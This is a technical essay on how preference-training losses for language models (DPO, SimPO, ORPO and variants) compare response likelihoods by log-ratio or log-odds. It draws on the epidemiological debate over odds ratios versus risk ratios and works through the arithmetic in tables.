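# Odds, probability ratios and log-ratios in preference losses: how the choice affects what a model learns

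## Preference pairs, likelihoods and ways to compare them

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model, a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The developer takes two responses to the same prompt, one of which a judge preferred, and adjusts the model to make the preferred response more probable relative to the other. The adjustment uses a formula called a preference loss, which combines the likelihoods the model gives the two responses into a single number and turns that number into a penalty for training to reduce.

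One can compare two likelihoods by dividing them, subtracting their logarithms, or converting them to odds first, and published methods differ in which they use. Epidemiologists have long argued over a similar choice when comparing the risk of an illness in two groups of people.

### Preference pairs and the reference model

Before preference training, a developer usually carries out supervised fine-tuning, which raises the likelihood of each token in example responses supplied by people or other models. This teaches the model the general manner of a good answer, but the loss has no term for responses the model should avoid. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) showed the effect of this omission in *ORPO* by fine-tuning OPT-350M, a small open model, on only the preferred responses from a dataset of human judgements. The log-likelihood of both the preferred and the rejected responses rose, even though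 the model never saw the rejected ones in training.

A preference pair consists of a prompt, a preferred response (W, for winner) and a rejected response (L, for loser). In the procedure described in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the fine-tuned model writes both responses and a human labeller picks one. The judge can also be a program. For some of its experiments, *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) sampled five responses per prompt, scored them with an automatic ranker, and kept the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses as the pair.

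A preference pair records which response won but not how clear the win was. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, define the preference probability as the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers one response to the other, and treat each label as one random draw with that chance. A pair on which 55 of 100 people would choose the winning response can therefore produce the same record as a pair on which 95 would.

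The response likelihood, P(W) or P(L), is the probability that the model assigns to the whole response given the prompt. It is the product of the token probabilities, so it shrinks quickly with length. A response of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a likelihood of about 0.00003. Some methods instead use the length-normalised likelihood, G(W) or G(L), which is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. It is 0.9 in this example, but it is not the probability of any event.

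Many methods also keep a reference model, a frozen copy of the model from the start of preference training. The loss uses its likelihoods, P_ref(W) and P_ref(L), to measure how far the likelihood of each response has moved since then.

### From judgements to a loss

Most preference losses rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons that also serves to rank sports teams and chess players. Each response has a reward r, a number for its quality, and the probability q that a judge prefers W to L is

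q = e^r(W) / (e^r(W) + e^r(L)).

The probability that the judge prefers L has the same denominator, with e^r(L) on top. Dividing the first by the second gives the odds of the preference, and taking the logarithm leaves a plain subtraction:

log( q / (1 − q) ) = r(W) − r(L).

So the log-odds of a preference equal the difference in reward. If 80% of judges prefer W, the odds are 4 to 1 and the reward difference is log 4, or about 1.39 (all logarithms here are natural). Adding the same amount to both rewards leaves the preference probability unchanged. The model is an assumption about judges, and it can be wrong. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of these methods, gives the example of preferences that run in a circle, with A over B, B over C and C over A, which no set of rewards can reproduce.

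To fit rewards to recorded choices, one maximises the probability of the choices that judges actually made. This yields the logistic loss:

loss = −log σ(margin), where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)).

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. For a reward model, the margin is r(W) − r(L). The loss is 0.69 at a margin of 0, 0.13 at +2, and 2.13 at −2. A larger margin always lowers the loss, which approaches zero but never reaches it.

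The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses this loss to train a separate reward model. The developer then trains the language model to maximize the reward minus a penalty for differing from the reference model. The standard penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence multiplied by a coefficient β, which sets the penalty's strength. The KL divergence is the average of log(P/P_ref) over responses that the language model generates.

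Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip the separate reward model. Under the KL penalty, the best attainable model has a known form, P(y) = P_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z, where y is any response and Z is a constant for the prompt that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solved for the reward, the equation reads

r(y) = β log( P(y) / P_ref(y) ) + β log Z.

Z is very hard to compute because it sums over every possible response. But the Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and Z cancels in that difference, leaving a margin written entirely in terms of likelihoods.

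### The DPO, SimPO and ORPO losses

Three methods recur throughout the literature on this subject. For a single preference pair their losses are as follows.

**DPO** (direct preference optimization):

−log σ( β · ( log( P(W)/P_ref(W) ) − log( P(L)/P_ref(L) ) ) )

**SimPO** (simple preference optimization):

−log σ( β · ( log G(W) − log G(L) ) − γ )

**ORPO** (odds ratio preference optimization):

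−log G(W) − λ · log σ( log( G(W)/(1 − G(W)) ) − log( G(L)/(1 − G(L)) ) )

DPO was designed to achieve the goal of RLHF without a reward model or reinforcement learning. Meng and colleagues designed SimPO to work without a reference model and to train on the average log-likelihood per token, which is close to the quantity that guides text generation. The constant γ is a target that the difference between the preferred and rejected responses has to exceed. ORPO combines supervised fine-tuning and preference training in one stage, also without a reference model. Its first term is the fine-tuning loss on the preferred response, and λ weights the preference term.

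The contrast function is the expression in each formula that compares the likelihoods of W and L, and the margin is its value for one pair. DPO and SimPO use a log-ratio contrast, which is a difference between two log-likelihoods. ORPO uses a log-odds contrast.

Because DPO compares likelihoods with those of a reference model, its margin can be positive even when the rejected response is more likely than the preferred one. Suppose training raises the likelihood of W from 0.1 to 0.2 and leaves L at 0.4. The DPO margin is then β times log 2, which is positive, although L is still twice as likely as W. Meng and colleagues found that after DPO training, only about half of the training pairs had a higher average log-likelihood for the preferred response than for the rejected one.

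### One pair, four comparisons

Suppose the likelihoods in a pair are 0.6 for W and 0.3 for L. All but very short responses have far lower likelihoods, but these values make the arithmetic easy to follow. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the logarithm of the odds.

| Quantity | W | L | Comparison of W with L |
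|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, p | 0.6 | 0.3 | Ratio: 0.6 / 0.3 = 2 |
| Log-probability, log p | −0.51 | −1.20 | Log-ratio: 0.69 |
| Odds, p/(1 − p) | 1.5 | 0.43 | Odds ratio: 1.5 / 0.43 = 3.5 |
| Log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)) | 0.41 | −0.85 | Difference in log-odds: 1.25 |

The ratio in the first row is what epidemiologists call a risk ratio, and the difference in log-odds is the logarithm of the odds ratio. If neither is scaled first, the logistic loss is 0.41 for the log-ratio and 0.25 for the log-odds difference, so the same two likelihoods leave less loss to reduce when they are compared by log-odds.

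A common mistake is to read the odds ratio as a ratio of probabilities. Hong and colleagues, for example, explain it as how much more likely the model is to generate W than L. In the table's example, the model is twice as likely to generate W, but the odds ratio is 3.5. The two ratios are nearly equal when both probabilities are small and can diverge as either probability grows.

### What "probability ratio" means in the ORPO paper

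Hong and colleagues justify the odds ratio by comparing it with what they call the probability ratio, P(W)/P(L), which they attribute to DPO and related methods. Their evidence compares the logarithms of the two ratios (1.25 and 0.69 in the example), not the ratios themselves (3.5 and 2). To illustrate their argument, they drew 50,000 pairs of random numbers between 0 and 1 and plotted the distributions of the difference in log-odds and of β(log X₁ − log X₂), which is a log-ratio scaled by β. The loss they trained for comparison also passes the logarithm of the probability ratio to the sigmoid.

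*RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2024) uses the vocabulary even more loosely, calling p/(1 − p) an "odds ratio" although it is the odds of a single event. With any new method, it is safest to ignore the name and read what goes into the sigmoid.

A third option is to use the raw ratio, without taking its logarithm. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) replaces the logarithm in DPO with z + log z, where z is P/P_ref for one response. If both responses start at 0.3 and training lifts W to 0.6, then z is 2 for W and 1 for L. With β set to 1, the DPO margin is 0.69 and the new margin is 1.69. The extra term comes from adding a second penalty, the chi-squared divergence, which penalises large departures from the reference model more heavily than the KL penalty does. Here, as in DPO, the choice of penalty determines the contrast. *The Differences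 Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) points out that the log-odds contrast does not follow as directly from a reinforcement-learning objective, but includes it in the comparison because it has worked.

*Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2025) also uses raw ratios in a family of losses. It defines R = [(P(L)/P_ref(L)) / (P(W)/P_ref(W))]^β. The DPO loss is then log(1 + R), and two other losses in the family are R + log R and R² − 2/R. Because R equals e^(−margin) for the DPO margin, every loss in this family is a different penalty on the same log-ratio contrast. The proposal of Huang and colleagues adds the raw ratio separately for each response, so the result depends on more than the DPO margin.

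*AlphaPO* (2025) replaces SimPO's logarithm with a power, scoring each response by −G^(−α)/α. As α goes to zero, this score approaches SimPO's logarithm, up to a constant that cancels within the pair. At α = −1 the score is G itself, so the contrast for likelihoods of 0.6 and 0.3 is their difference, 0.3.

### Odds of preferring and odds of writing

Odds enter preference training at two points, and much of the confusion comes from running them together.

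The odds in the Bradley–Terry model belong to the judge. They compare the chance that the judge prefers W with the chance that the judge prefers L, and they would be the same whatever model was in training. The odds in ORPO are built from the model's likelihood of writing a response. They set the likelihood of W against everything else the model might have written, of which L is only a tiny part. (Strictly, ORPO feeds in the length-normalised likelihood, so even this reading is loose.)

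A preference model is easily confused with the reward it compares. In its summary of methods, Raheja and Pochhi's survey lists Bradley–Terry as the preference model for DPO and SimPO, but "odds ratio" for ORPO. ORPO passes its margin through the same logistic loss as the other two, so in effect it also uses the Bradley–Terry model, with the log-odds of generating a response as the reward.

Kim and colleagues give an equation that connects the judge's odds to the model's likelihoods. For the model that minimises the DPO loss,

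P(W)/P(L) = P_ref(W)/P_ref(L) × ( q / (1 − q) )^(1/β).

The left side is a ratio of likelihoods, and odds appear only on the right, where they describe the judge's preference. Suppose the reference model gives both responses the same likelihood and 80% of judges prefer W. With β = 1, the trained model should write W four times as often as L. With β = 0.1, the value Hong and colleagues used for their comparison DPO models, the target ratio is 4 to the tenth power, or slightly over a million to one, which is a near-total preference for W even though 20% of judges prefer L.

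The likelihood ratio P(W)/P(L) is the odds of W among the occasions when the model writes either W or L. W's share of those occasions is P(W)/(P(W) + P(L)), which is two thirds for likelihoods of 0.6 and 0.3. Considering only W and L matches the judge's task of choosing between two given responses. The log-odds contrast also includes 1 − p, so it depends on the absolute level of each likelihood.

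That level is where the contrasts part. Consider three pairs in which W is always twice as likely as L:

| Likelihoods of W and L | Log-ratio | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 and 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| 0.6 and 0.3 | 0.69 | 1.25 |
| 0.98 and 0.49 | 0.69 | 3.93 |

A log-ratio contrast without a reference model gives all three pairs the same margin, but a log-odds contrast gives the last pair a much larger margin than the first.

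It is less certain whether this arithmetic affects the finished model. Gorbatovski and colleagues gave the main methods the same separate fine-tuning stage and the same scaling parameter β, tuned each one, and compared them on instruction-following and mathematics. The choice between log-ratio and log-odds scores mattered less than whether the loss compared the two responses with each other or scored each separately. This is good evidence about overall quality, which they measured mainly by win rates on two chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and ArenaHard. But a win rate averages over many kinds of behaviour, so two models can have the same win rate even if one apologises, refuses or hedges more. It is still an open question whether the choice of score changes which of these behaviours training reinforces, especially those that were almost certain or very rare before training.

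## What epidemiology's dispute over odds ratios and risk ratios teaches

Epidemiologists have long had to compare effects on outcomes that are rare in some groups and common in others. They usually start from the risk, or probability, of an outcome such as a stroke or a recovery. The baseline risk, p₀, is the risk without a treatment, and p₁ is the risk with it. The risk ratio is p₁/p₀. The odds ratio is p₁/(1 − p₁) divided by p₀/(1 − p₀). Both ratios are above 1 when a treatment raises the risk and below 1 when it lowers the risk, but they can give very different impressions of the size of the effect.

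### How the measures part as the baseline rises

| Risk without and with treatment | Risk ratio | Odds ratio | Risk ratio for the opposite outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 2% | 2 | 2.02 | 0.99 |
| 40% and 80% | 2 | 6 | 0.33 |
| 51% and 73.8% | 1.45 | 2.7 | 0.53 |
| 90% and 95% | 1.06 | 2.11 | 0.50 |

Going from 1% to 2% and going from 40% to 80% both double the risk, but the odds ratio is 2.02 for the rare outcome and 6 for the common one. When the risk rises from 90% to 95%, the risk ratio is about 1.06, close to the value of 1 that indicates no effect, while the odds ratio is about 2.11.

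The figures of 51% and 73.8% come from a trial of subsidised malaria tests for people with a fever, which Gallis and Turner (2019) use in *Relative Measures of Association for Binary Outcomes* to show how easily readers misinterpret odds ratios. In the control group, 51 of 100 people took a test, compared with 76 of 103 in the subsidised group. Someone who read the odds ratio of 2.7 as "2.7 times as likely" would have to believe that 138% of the subsidised group took a test. Gallis and Turner also found this mistake in a news report, which said that people who showed signs of alcohol dependence were six times more likely to feel aggressive when drinking. That number came from an odds ratio, and the proportions in the original study give a risk ratio of 3.1.

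Gnardellis, Notara and colleagues (2022), in *Overestimation of Relative Risk and Prevalence Ratio*, give the formula that connects the two measures:

odds ratio = risk ratio × (1 − p₀)/(1 − p₁).

The odds ratio and the risk ratio are nearly equal when both risks are small, because 1 − p₀ and 1 − p₁ are then close to 1. Epidemiologists commonly rely on this rare-outcome approximation when the outcome's frequency is below about 10%. The approximation can fail if only the baseline risk is low. If a treatment raises a risk from 5% to 50%, the risk ratio is 10 and the odds ratio is 19.

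The risk ratio also has a ceiling of 1/p₀, because p₁ cannot exceed 1. Msaouel, Lee and Thall (2021), in *Making Patient-Specific Treatment Decisions Using Prognostic Variables and Utilities of Clinical Outcomes*, point out that a risk ratio of 2 is possible only if the baseline is at most 0.5, since doubling a baseline of 0.6 would give a probability of 1.2. At a baseline of 90% the ceiling is 1.11, so the risk ratio of 1.06 in the table looks negligible although it represents half of the largest possible increase. The odds ratio has no ceiling at any baseline below 1, because odds can grow without limit.

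The last column of the table shows the effect of counting the opposite outcome. A treatment that raises recovery from 90% to 95% also cuts non-recovery from 10% to 5%. The risk ratio is 1.06 for recovery and 0.50 for non-recovery, and calculating one from the other requires the baseline. The odds ratio is 2.11 for recovery and 1/2.11, or 0.47, for non-recovery, so relabelling the outcome only replaces the odds ratio with its reciprocal, which changes the sign of its logarithm but not the size.

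Gnardellis and colleagues used records of 132 breast cancer patients to compare five-year mortality between two types of tumour, adjusting for age and several features of the disease. They then repeated the analysis with survival as the outcome. The odds ratio changed from 5.25 to 0.19, the reciprocal of 5.25. The risk ratio changed from 1.94 to 0.40, although the reciprocal of 1.94 is 0.52. Anyone who reports a risk ratio must choose which outcome to count, and that choice affects how large the effect appears.

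### The case for the odds ratio

Doctors often have patients whose baseline risk differs from that of the people in a trial. If a measure of the treatment's effect is the same at every baseline risk, a doctor can apply the trial's value to a patient's baseline risk to calculate the patient's risk under treatment. Epidemiologists call such a measure portable.

Doi, Furuya-Kanamori and colleagues (2020), in *Questionable utility of the relative risk in clinical research*, argued that the odds ratio is portable and the risk ratio is not, and that clinical researchers should stop using the risk ratio as their main measure. In their hypothetical example, 77% of people with lung cancer smoke at least ten cigarettes a day, as do 58% of people without it. The odds ratio depends only on these two percentages and equals (77/23)/(58/42), or 2.42. The risk ratio also depends on how common the cancer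 is, and falls from 2.24 to 1.11 as the share of the population with cancer rises from 10% to 90%.

The algebra is correct. It assumes, as Doi and colleagues state, that the two percentages do not depend on how common the disease is. They think this is reasonable because the percentages come from separate groups, the ill and the healthy. But suppose a new cause makes the disease more common by multiplying everyone's risk by the same factor. Proportionally more smokers than non-smokers then leave the healthy group, so the percentage of smokers among the healthy falls. The risk ratio stays constant, while the odds ratio changes.

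Doi and colleagues collected 140,620 trials from the Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews, a large library of meta-analyses (pooled analyses of several studies on one question). Across these trials, the odds ratio was not associated with how common the outcome was, but the risk ratio moved towards 1 as the outcome became more common.

The choice between odds ratios and risk ratios can affect treatment decisions. One example is a meta-analysis of hormone treatment for prostate cancer, in which mortality ranged from 2% to 59% between studies. The pooled odds ratio was 0.64 and the pooled risk ratio was 0.75. For patients with a 10% baseline risk of death, the odds ratio implies that treating about 30 people prevents one death, while the risk ratio implies that it takes 40.

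Earlier, Wang, Boissel and Nony (2009), in *Revisiting the relationship between baseline risk and risk under treatment*, had looked for a biological reason why the odds ratio might be constant. They assumed that the log-odds of an outcome rise linearly with some bodily quantity, such as blood pressure, and that a drug shifts this quantity by an amount that depends only on the drug and the dose. The baseline then cancels, so the log of the odds ratio depends only on the drug, the dose and the slope of the line. Wang and colleagues warned that the result depends strongly on their starting models, which may fail for drugs that have irreversible effects or to which patients develop tolerance. They also modelled a drug with a second, harmful action that could independently cause the same outcome. In this model the drug harmed patients at low risk and helped those at moderate risk, so no single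 odds ratio could describe its effect.

### The replies

Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Is OR "portable" in meta-analysis?*, objected that the Cochrane analysis had mixed trials of unrelated treatments, which could hide a relationship between the odds ratio and the baseline risk within each treatment. They calculated the correlation between the two within each of 40,243 meta-analyses with at least three studies. In nearly half of them, the absolute rank correlation exceeded 0.5. Most correlations were negative, meaning that odds ratios tended to be smaller in studies with higher baseline risks.

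This is the right comparison, but part of the pattern would appear even if the true odds ratio were constant. With only three studies, chance alone puts the two rankings in perfect agreement or perfect opposition a third of the time. The control group's measured risk is also both the baseline and part of the odds ratio. If by chance more people than usual fall ill in the control group, the measured baseline goes up and the measured odds ratio goes down, so noise alone can produce a negative correlation. Xiao and colleagues recommend a statistical model that estimates the two groups' risks jointly, partly because simpler methods handle the baseline badly. Using meta-analysis data on sumatriptan, a headache drug, they found that the odds ratio, the risk ratio and the difference in risk all varied strongly with the baseline.

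They also defended the risk ratio's dependence on the baseline as an advantage. They expect readers to regard a treatment that raises a probability from 96% to 99.5% as having a small effect, which the risk ratio of 1.04 conveys better than the odds ratio of 8.29. This argument is persuasive if the common outcome is the one that matters. But if the remaining 4% are deaths, the treatment has cut deaths to an eighth, and a risk ratio of 1.04 obscures that reduction.

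The biostatistician Frank Harrell joined the original group for its reply. In *The odds ratio is "portable" but not the relative risk*, Doi, Furuya-Kanamori and colleagues (2021) called misreading odds ratios a trivial problem compared with a lack of portability. They recommended analysing data with odds ratios and converting the final result into risks for readers. They also dismissed the complaint that a whole population's odds ratio need not be an average of the odds ratios in its subgroups, saying that this is expected and not a bias.

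Xiao, Chu and colleagues (2021) replied again in *Odds Ratios are far from "portable"*. They called the argument circular because Doi's group had assumed a model with a constant odds ratio and then shown that the odds ratio was constant in it. This time they examined both measures, in 20,198 meta-analyses. They found that neither measure was consistently less related to the baseline across settings, and they cited meta-analyses in which the risk ratio is portable and the odds ratio is not. They concluded that neither measure is portable everywhere and that researchers should report how an effect varies with the baseline.

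The charge of circularity against the smoking example is fair, because the example shows what follows from a constant odds ratio but cannot show that real treatments have one. The remaining argument for odds ratios is that risk ratios have a ceiling. Campbell and Jansen (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, accept that the same odds ratio can hold in studies with widely different baselines, whereas the same risk ratio cannot, because the risk ratio is bounded. A constant odds ratio is therefore possible over the whole range of baselines, but this does not show that any particular drug has one.

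### What makes a measure constant

Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2023) proved in *Risk Ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* that each of the usual measures has a model of how a treatment works in which that measure captures the effect in each subgroup separately from the baseline. In the model for the risk ratio, the treatment multiplies each person's risk, while in the model for the odds ratio, it adds a fixed amount to the log-odds. Whether a measure is constant therefore depends on what the treatment does to people, not on algebra alone.

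Their clearest example, which they take from earlier work, is an imaginary trial of Russian roulette. The gun kills one player in six, whoever is playing. Over the following month players may also die of other causes, with probability b, so a player's total risk of death is b + (1 − b)/6. The gun has the same effect on everyone, but most measures change with b:

| Risk of death without the gun | With the gun | Risk ratio | Odds ratio | Ratio of survival probabilities |
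|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17.5% | 17.5 | 21 | 0.83 |
| 50% | 58.3% | 1.17 | 1.4 | 0.83 |

Only the ratio of survival probabilities is constant, at five sixths. The gun can kill only people who would otherwise have lived, so it is natural to compare the probabilities of survival. Colnet and colleagues use this reasoning to derive a general rule that the statistician Mindel Sheps had proposed in 1958. One should compare the probabilities of avoiding the bad outcome if the treatment only ever causes it, and the probabilities of suffering it if the treatment only ever prevents it. The rule requires that the treatment never has the opposite effect on anyone, which a trial usually cannot confirm.

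Blood pressure drugs fit the second half of the rule in the data Colnet and colleagues use. The baseline five-year stroke risk was 20% for people with moderately raised blood pressure and 1.5% for people with mildly raised pressure. The risk ratio was 0.6 in both groups, and the odds ratio was slightly different, at 0.55 in the moderate group and 0.60 in the mild group. The risk difference (p₁ − p₀) was a reduction of 8 percentage points in the moderate group and 0.6 points in the mild group.

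Despite this example, their main theorem favours the risk difference. Among measures whose population value is a weighted average of the subgroup values, only the risk difference (or a simple rescaling of it) can separate the effect from the baseline both within subgroups and in the whole population. Carrying a risk difference to a new population requires adjusting only for characteristics that change the treatment's effect and are more common or less common there. Other measures generally also require adjusting for characteristics that affect only the baseline.

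The theorem covers only measures that are weighted averages of this kind. The odds ratio is not one, so the theorem does not show whether it is better or worse than the risk ratio. The theorem also assumes that the effect, measured as a difference, does not depend on the baseline. Russian roulette breaks this condition, and so does any treatment near the limits, because a risk of 95% cannot rise by 10 points. "Easier to generalise" here means that one needs to know less about the new population if the condition holds, though the risk difference may still be different there.

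### Where DPO and ORPO fit

A risk ratio compares the probability of one outcome under two conditions. If we treat preference training as the exposure and writing a particular response as the outcome, the reference model gives the baseline risk and the trained model gives the new risk. The ratio P(W)/P_ref(W) in DPO's formula is then a risk ratio in the epidemiological sense, and P(L)/P_ref(L) is a risk ratio for a different outcome.

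DPO subtracts the logarithms of these two risk ratios, which amounts to dividing one by the other. One can rearrange the result:

[P(W)/P_ref(W)] / [P(L)/P_ref(L)] = [P(W)/P(L)] / [P_ref(W)/P_ref(L)].

The right-hand side is an odds ratio, since P(W)/P(L) is the odds of W against L and the formula divides the odds after training by the odds before training. In the earlier example with a DPO margin of β log 2, W's share of the occasions when the model writes either W or L rose from 20% to 33%, which doubled its odds from 0.25 to 0.5. So DPO, which the ORPO paper associates with the probability ratio, has an odds ratio inside its margin. A rise in W's share from 80% to 89%, or from 99% to 99.5%, would also double the odds and give about the same margin.

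ORPO compares two outcomes, writing W and writing L, under a single model, and divides the odds of one by the odds of the other. In medicine, this would be like dividing the odds of dying of cancer by the odds of dying of heart disease in the same group of patients. The result is a legitimate number, but it does not measure the effect of a treatment, and there is no untreated group to serve as a baseline. SimPO also compares two outcomes under one model, so its ratio is calculated like a risk ratio but cannot be interpreted as one.

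| Quantity | What it compares | Epidemiological equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| P(W)/P_ref(W), within DPO | One response, after and before training | Risk ratio |
| DPO margin divided by β | The choice between W and L, after and before training | Logarithm of an odds ratio |
| G(W)/G(L), within SimPO | Two responses under one model | None |
| ORPO's odds ratio | The odds of two responses under one model | None |

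ORPO's inputs also differ from an epidemiologist's. In a trial, the two risks come from separate groups of people, so each can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Two different responses to one prompt exclude each other, so their probabilities can add up to at most 1. If P(W) is 0.9, P(L) cannot be more than 0.1. The length-normalised likelihoods in ORPO, G(W) and G(L), do not have this restriction and could be 0.98 and 0.49, for example. But 1 − G(W) is not the probability that the model writes something other than W.

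### Which lessons carry over

The same arithmetic applies to preference losses because it needs only numbers between 0 and 1, but its practical effect depends on those numbers. For two whole responses with likelihoods of 0.00006 and 0.00003, the probability ratio is 2 and the odds ratio is 2.00006, so the rare-outcome approximation is almost exact and a log-odds contrast would behave like a log-ratio contrast. For length-normalised likelihoods of 0.9 and 0.8, the log-ratio is 0.12 and the difference in log-odds is 0.81.

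The ceiling applies to any ratio of trained to reference probability. A response with a reference probability of 0.00003 could in principle become over 33,000 times as likely, but something the model already does 90% of the time can become at most 1.11 times as likely.

Relabelling symmetry is less useful in ORPO than in epidemiology. A doctor has good reason to count either deaths or survivors, but the opposite of writing W is writing any other text, and no preference label is about that. The relabelling that matters in a preference pair is swapping which response counts as preferred, which reverses the sign of both the log-ratio and the log-odds difference.

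The argument about portability is the least relevant part of the dispute for choosing a loss. Doi's group and Xiao's group disagree about how the effects of real treatments vary between patients, which is a factual question. The designer of a preference loss picks a contrast for training to increase, rather than estimating an existing effect, so evidence that drugs tend to have constant odds ratios would be no reason to train a model on odds. Colnet and colleagues' result that each measure has its own model of equal effects at different baselines is more useful, because each contrast likewise determines which changes in likelihood count as equally large. A log-ratio counts every doubling the same, while log-odds give more weight to a doubling that starts from a higher likelihood.

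The medical debate applies much more directly to measuring the effects of training after it is over. Comparing how often a model apologises before and after training means comparing one outcome under two conditions, as in a trial. Suppose the rate rises from 2% to 4% on coding questions, and someone wants to predict the new rate on customer complaints, where the model apologised 60% of the time before training. A constant risk ratio would predict 120%, which is impossible. A constant odds ratio would predict about 75% and a constant risk difference 62%, but only measuring the rate on complaints can show which of the three is closest.

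The two medical camps are closer on how to report such a measurement than their titles suggest. Doi's group wants odds ratios converted into risks before anyone interprets them, and Xiao's group wants the baseline reported alongside every measure. Msaouel and colleagues likewise distinguish the scale used to fit a model from the scale used to make decisions, and would convert from the first to the second using the patient's baseline risk. For a language model, this means reporting the rate of the behaviour before and after training, whatever contrast the loss used. A reader can calculate any of the measures from those two rates, but cannot recover the rates from a ratio alone.

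## Deciding which likelihood to compare

A preference loss can compare either the response likelihood, P, or the length-normalised likelihood, G. This choice comes before the choice between log-ratio and log-odds because, for most responses, it determines whether the log-ratio and log-odds differ.

### One pair on two scales

Suppose W and L are each 100 tokens long, and the average log-probability per token is −0.5 for W and −1.0 for L. A response's log-likelihood is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, which is −50 for W and −100 for L. Its length-normalised likelihood is the exponential of the average, which is e^−0.5 ≈ 0.607 for W and e^−1 ≈ 0.368 for L. The table also includes shorter responses with the same averages.

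| Likelihood compared | W | L | Log-ratio | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response, 100 tokens | 2 × 10⁻²² | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 50 | 50 |
| Whole response, 10 tokens | 0.0067 | 0.00005 | 5.00 | 5.01 |
| Whole response, 5 tokens | 0.082 | 0.0067 | 2.50 | 2.58 |
| Whole response, 1 token | 0.607 | 0.368 | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| Length-normalised, any length | 0.607 | 0.368 | 0.50 | 0.97 |

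If p stands for whichever likelihood the loss uses, the gap between the last two columns is

difference in log-odds − log-ratio = log( (1 − p(L)) / (1 − p(W)) ).

For the whole 100-token responses, this gap is about 2 × 10⁻²². Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so adding the gap to the log-ratio of 50 gives exactly 50. A version of ORPO that used whole-response likelihoods would therefore train like a log-ratio loss. With length-normalised likelihoods, the gap is 0.47, nearly as large as the corresponding log-ratio.

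At these averages, the gap is below 0.01 for responses of ten tokens, and most training responses are much longer. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports average lengths of 235 to 366 tokens in two versions of UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. The last two rows of the table are identical because length normalisation treats every response like a one-token answer with the same average log-probability.

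Hong and colleagues' argument for odds also depends on this choice. They drew random numbers evenly from 0 to 1, but the whole-response likelihoods of long texts are almost all close to 0. With realistic whole-response likelihoods and β = 1, their two distributions would have coincided.

### What length normalisation changes

Length normalisation divides a response's log-likelihood by the number of tokens in the response, n, so log G = (log P)/n. If W and L are equally long, this only rescales a log-ratio contrast, and changing β can undo the rescaling. In the 100-token example, β = 0.01 with whole-response likelihoods gives the same margin as β = 1 with length-normalised ones.

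This explains why published values of β differ so much. When Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned each method on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the best β was 0.003 for DPO and 1.0 for SimPO. For 250-token responses, DPO's 0.003 corresponds to 0.75 on the per-token scale. The comparison is rough because DPO also subtracts the reference model's log-likelihoods, but the two settings are much closer than they appear. Changing β cannot undo length normalisation in a log-odds contrast, because 1 − P is almost 1 for a long response, while 1 − G can be far below 1.

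If the responses differ in length, length normalisation can reverse the sign of the margin. Suppose W has 200 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.5, and L has 50 tokens with an average of −1.0. The log-likelihoods are −100 and −50, so without a reference model the whole-response log-ratio is −50, and the loss gives a strong gradient towards raising W relative to L. The length-normalised log-ratio is +0.5, so the pair is already in the desired order.

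Meng and colleagues argue that using whole-response likelihoods forces a model to inflate the probabilities of long sequences when the preferred response is longer. When they removed length normalisation from SimPO, the model wrote long, repetitive text, and its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell by at least 40% in both settings tested. When the preferred response was shorter, it ended up with a lower average log-likelihood than the rejected one, probably because shorter responses usually start with higher whole-response likelihoods, which leaves the loss little to correct.

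DPO is less vulnerable to the effect of length because it divides by the reference model's likelihood, which is also small for a long response. At the start of training the trained model and the reference model are identical, so every log-ratio is zero regardless of length. On held-out data, Meng and colleagues found that the rank correlation between average log-likelihood and response length was 0.82 for SimPO without length normalisation, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO. These correlations do not measure how long the models' own answers are, and DPO's answers were about as long as SimPO's or slightly shorter.

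Length can still affect DPO after training starts. If training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.01, the log-ratio rises by 3 for a 300-token response but by only 1 for a 100-token response. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report, gives this dependence on length as the reason for averaging DPO's log-ratios over the tokens. It uses β = 5, which is equivalent to β = 0.02 in ordinary DPO when responses are 250 tokens long.

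*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites experiments in which DPO's log-ratio correlated only weakly with length on data like the training pairs, but substantially on responses written by the trained model. A check on the training pairs alone can therefore miss the correlation. Adding a length penalty shortened the outputs, but in 11 of 12 settings length still explained 19% to 37% of the variation in the log-ratio.

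Averaging DPO's log-ratios in this way gives a method called LN-DPO, which keeps the reference model, so length normalisation and the use of a reference model are separate choices. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) credits LN-DPO with more concise responses and more stable training. Zhao and colleagues also found that its responses were shorter than ordinary DPO's, whatever the value of β.

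| Method | Likelihood | Reference model | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Whole response | Yes | Log-ratio |
| IPO (identity preference optimization) | Whole response | Yes | Log-ratio |
| LN-DPO | Length-normalised | Yes | Log-ratio |
| SimPO | Length-normalised | No | Log-ratio |
| ORPO | Length-normalised | No | Log-odds |
| ASFT (aligned supervised fine-tuning) | Length-normalised | No | Log-odds |

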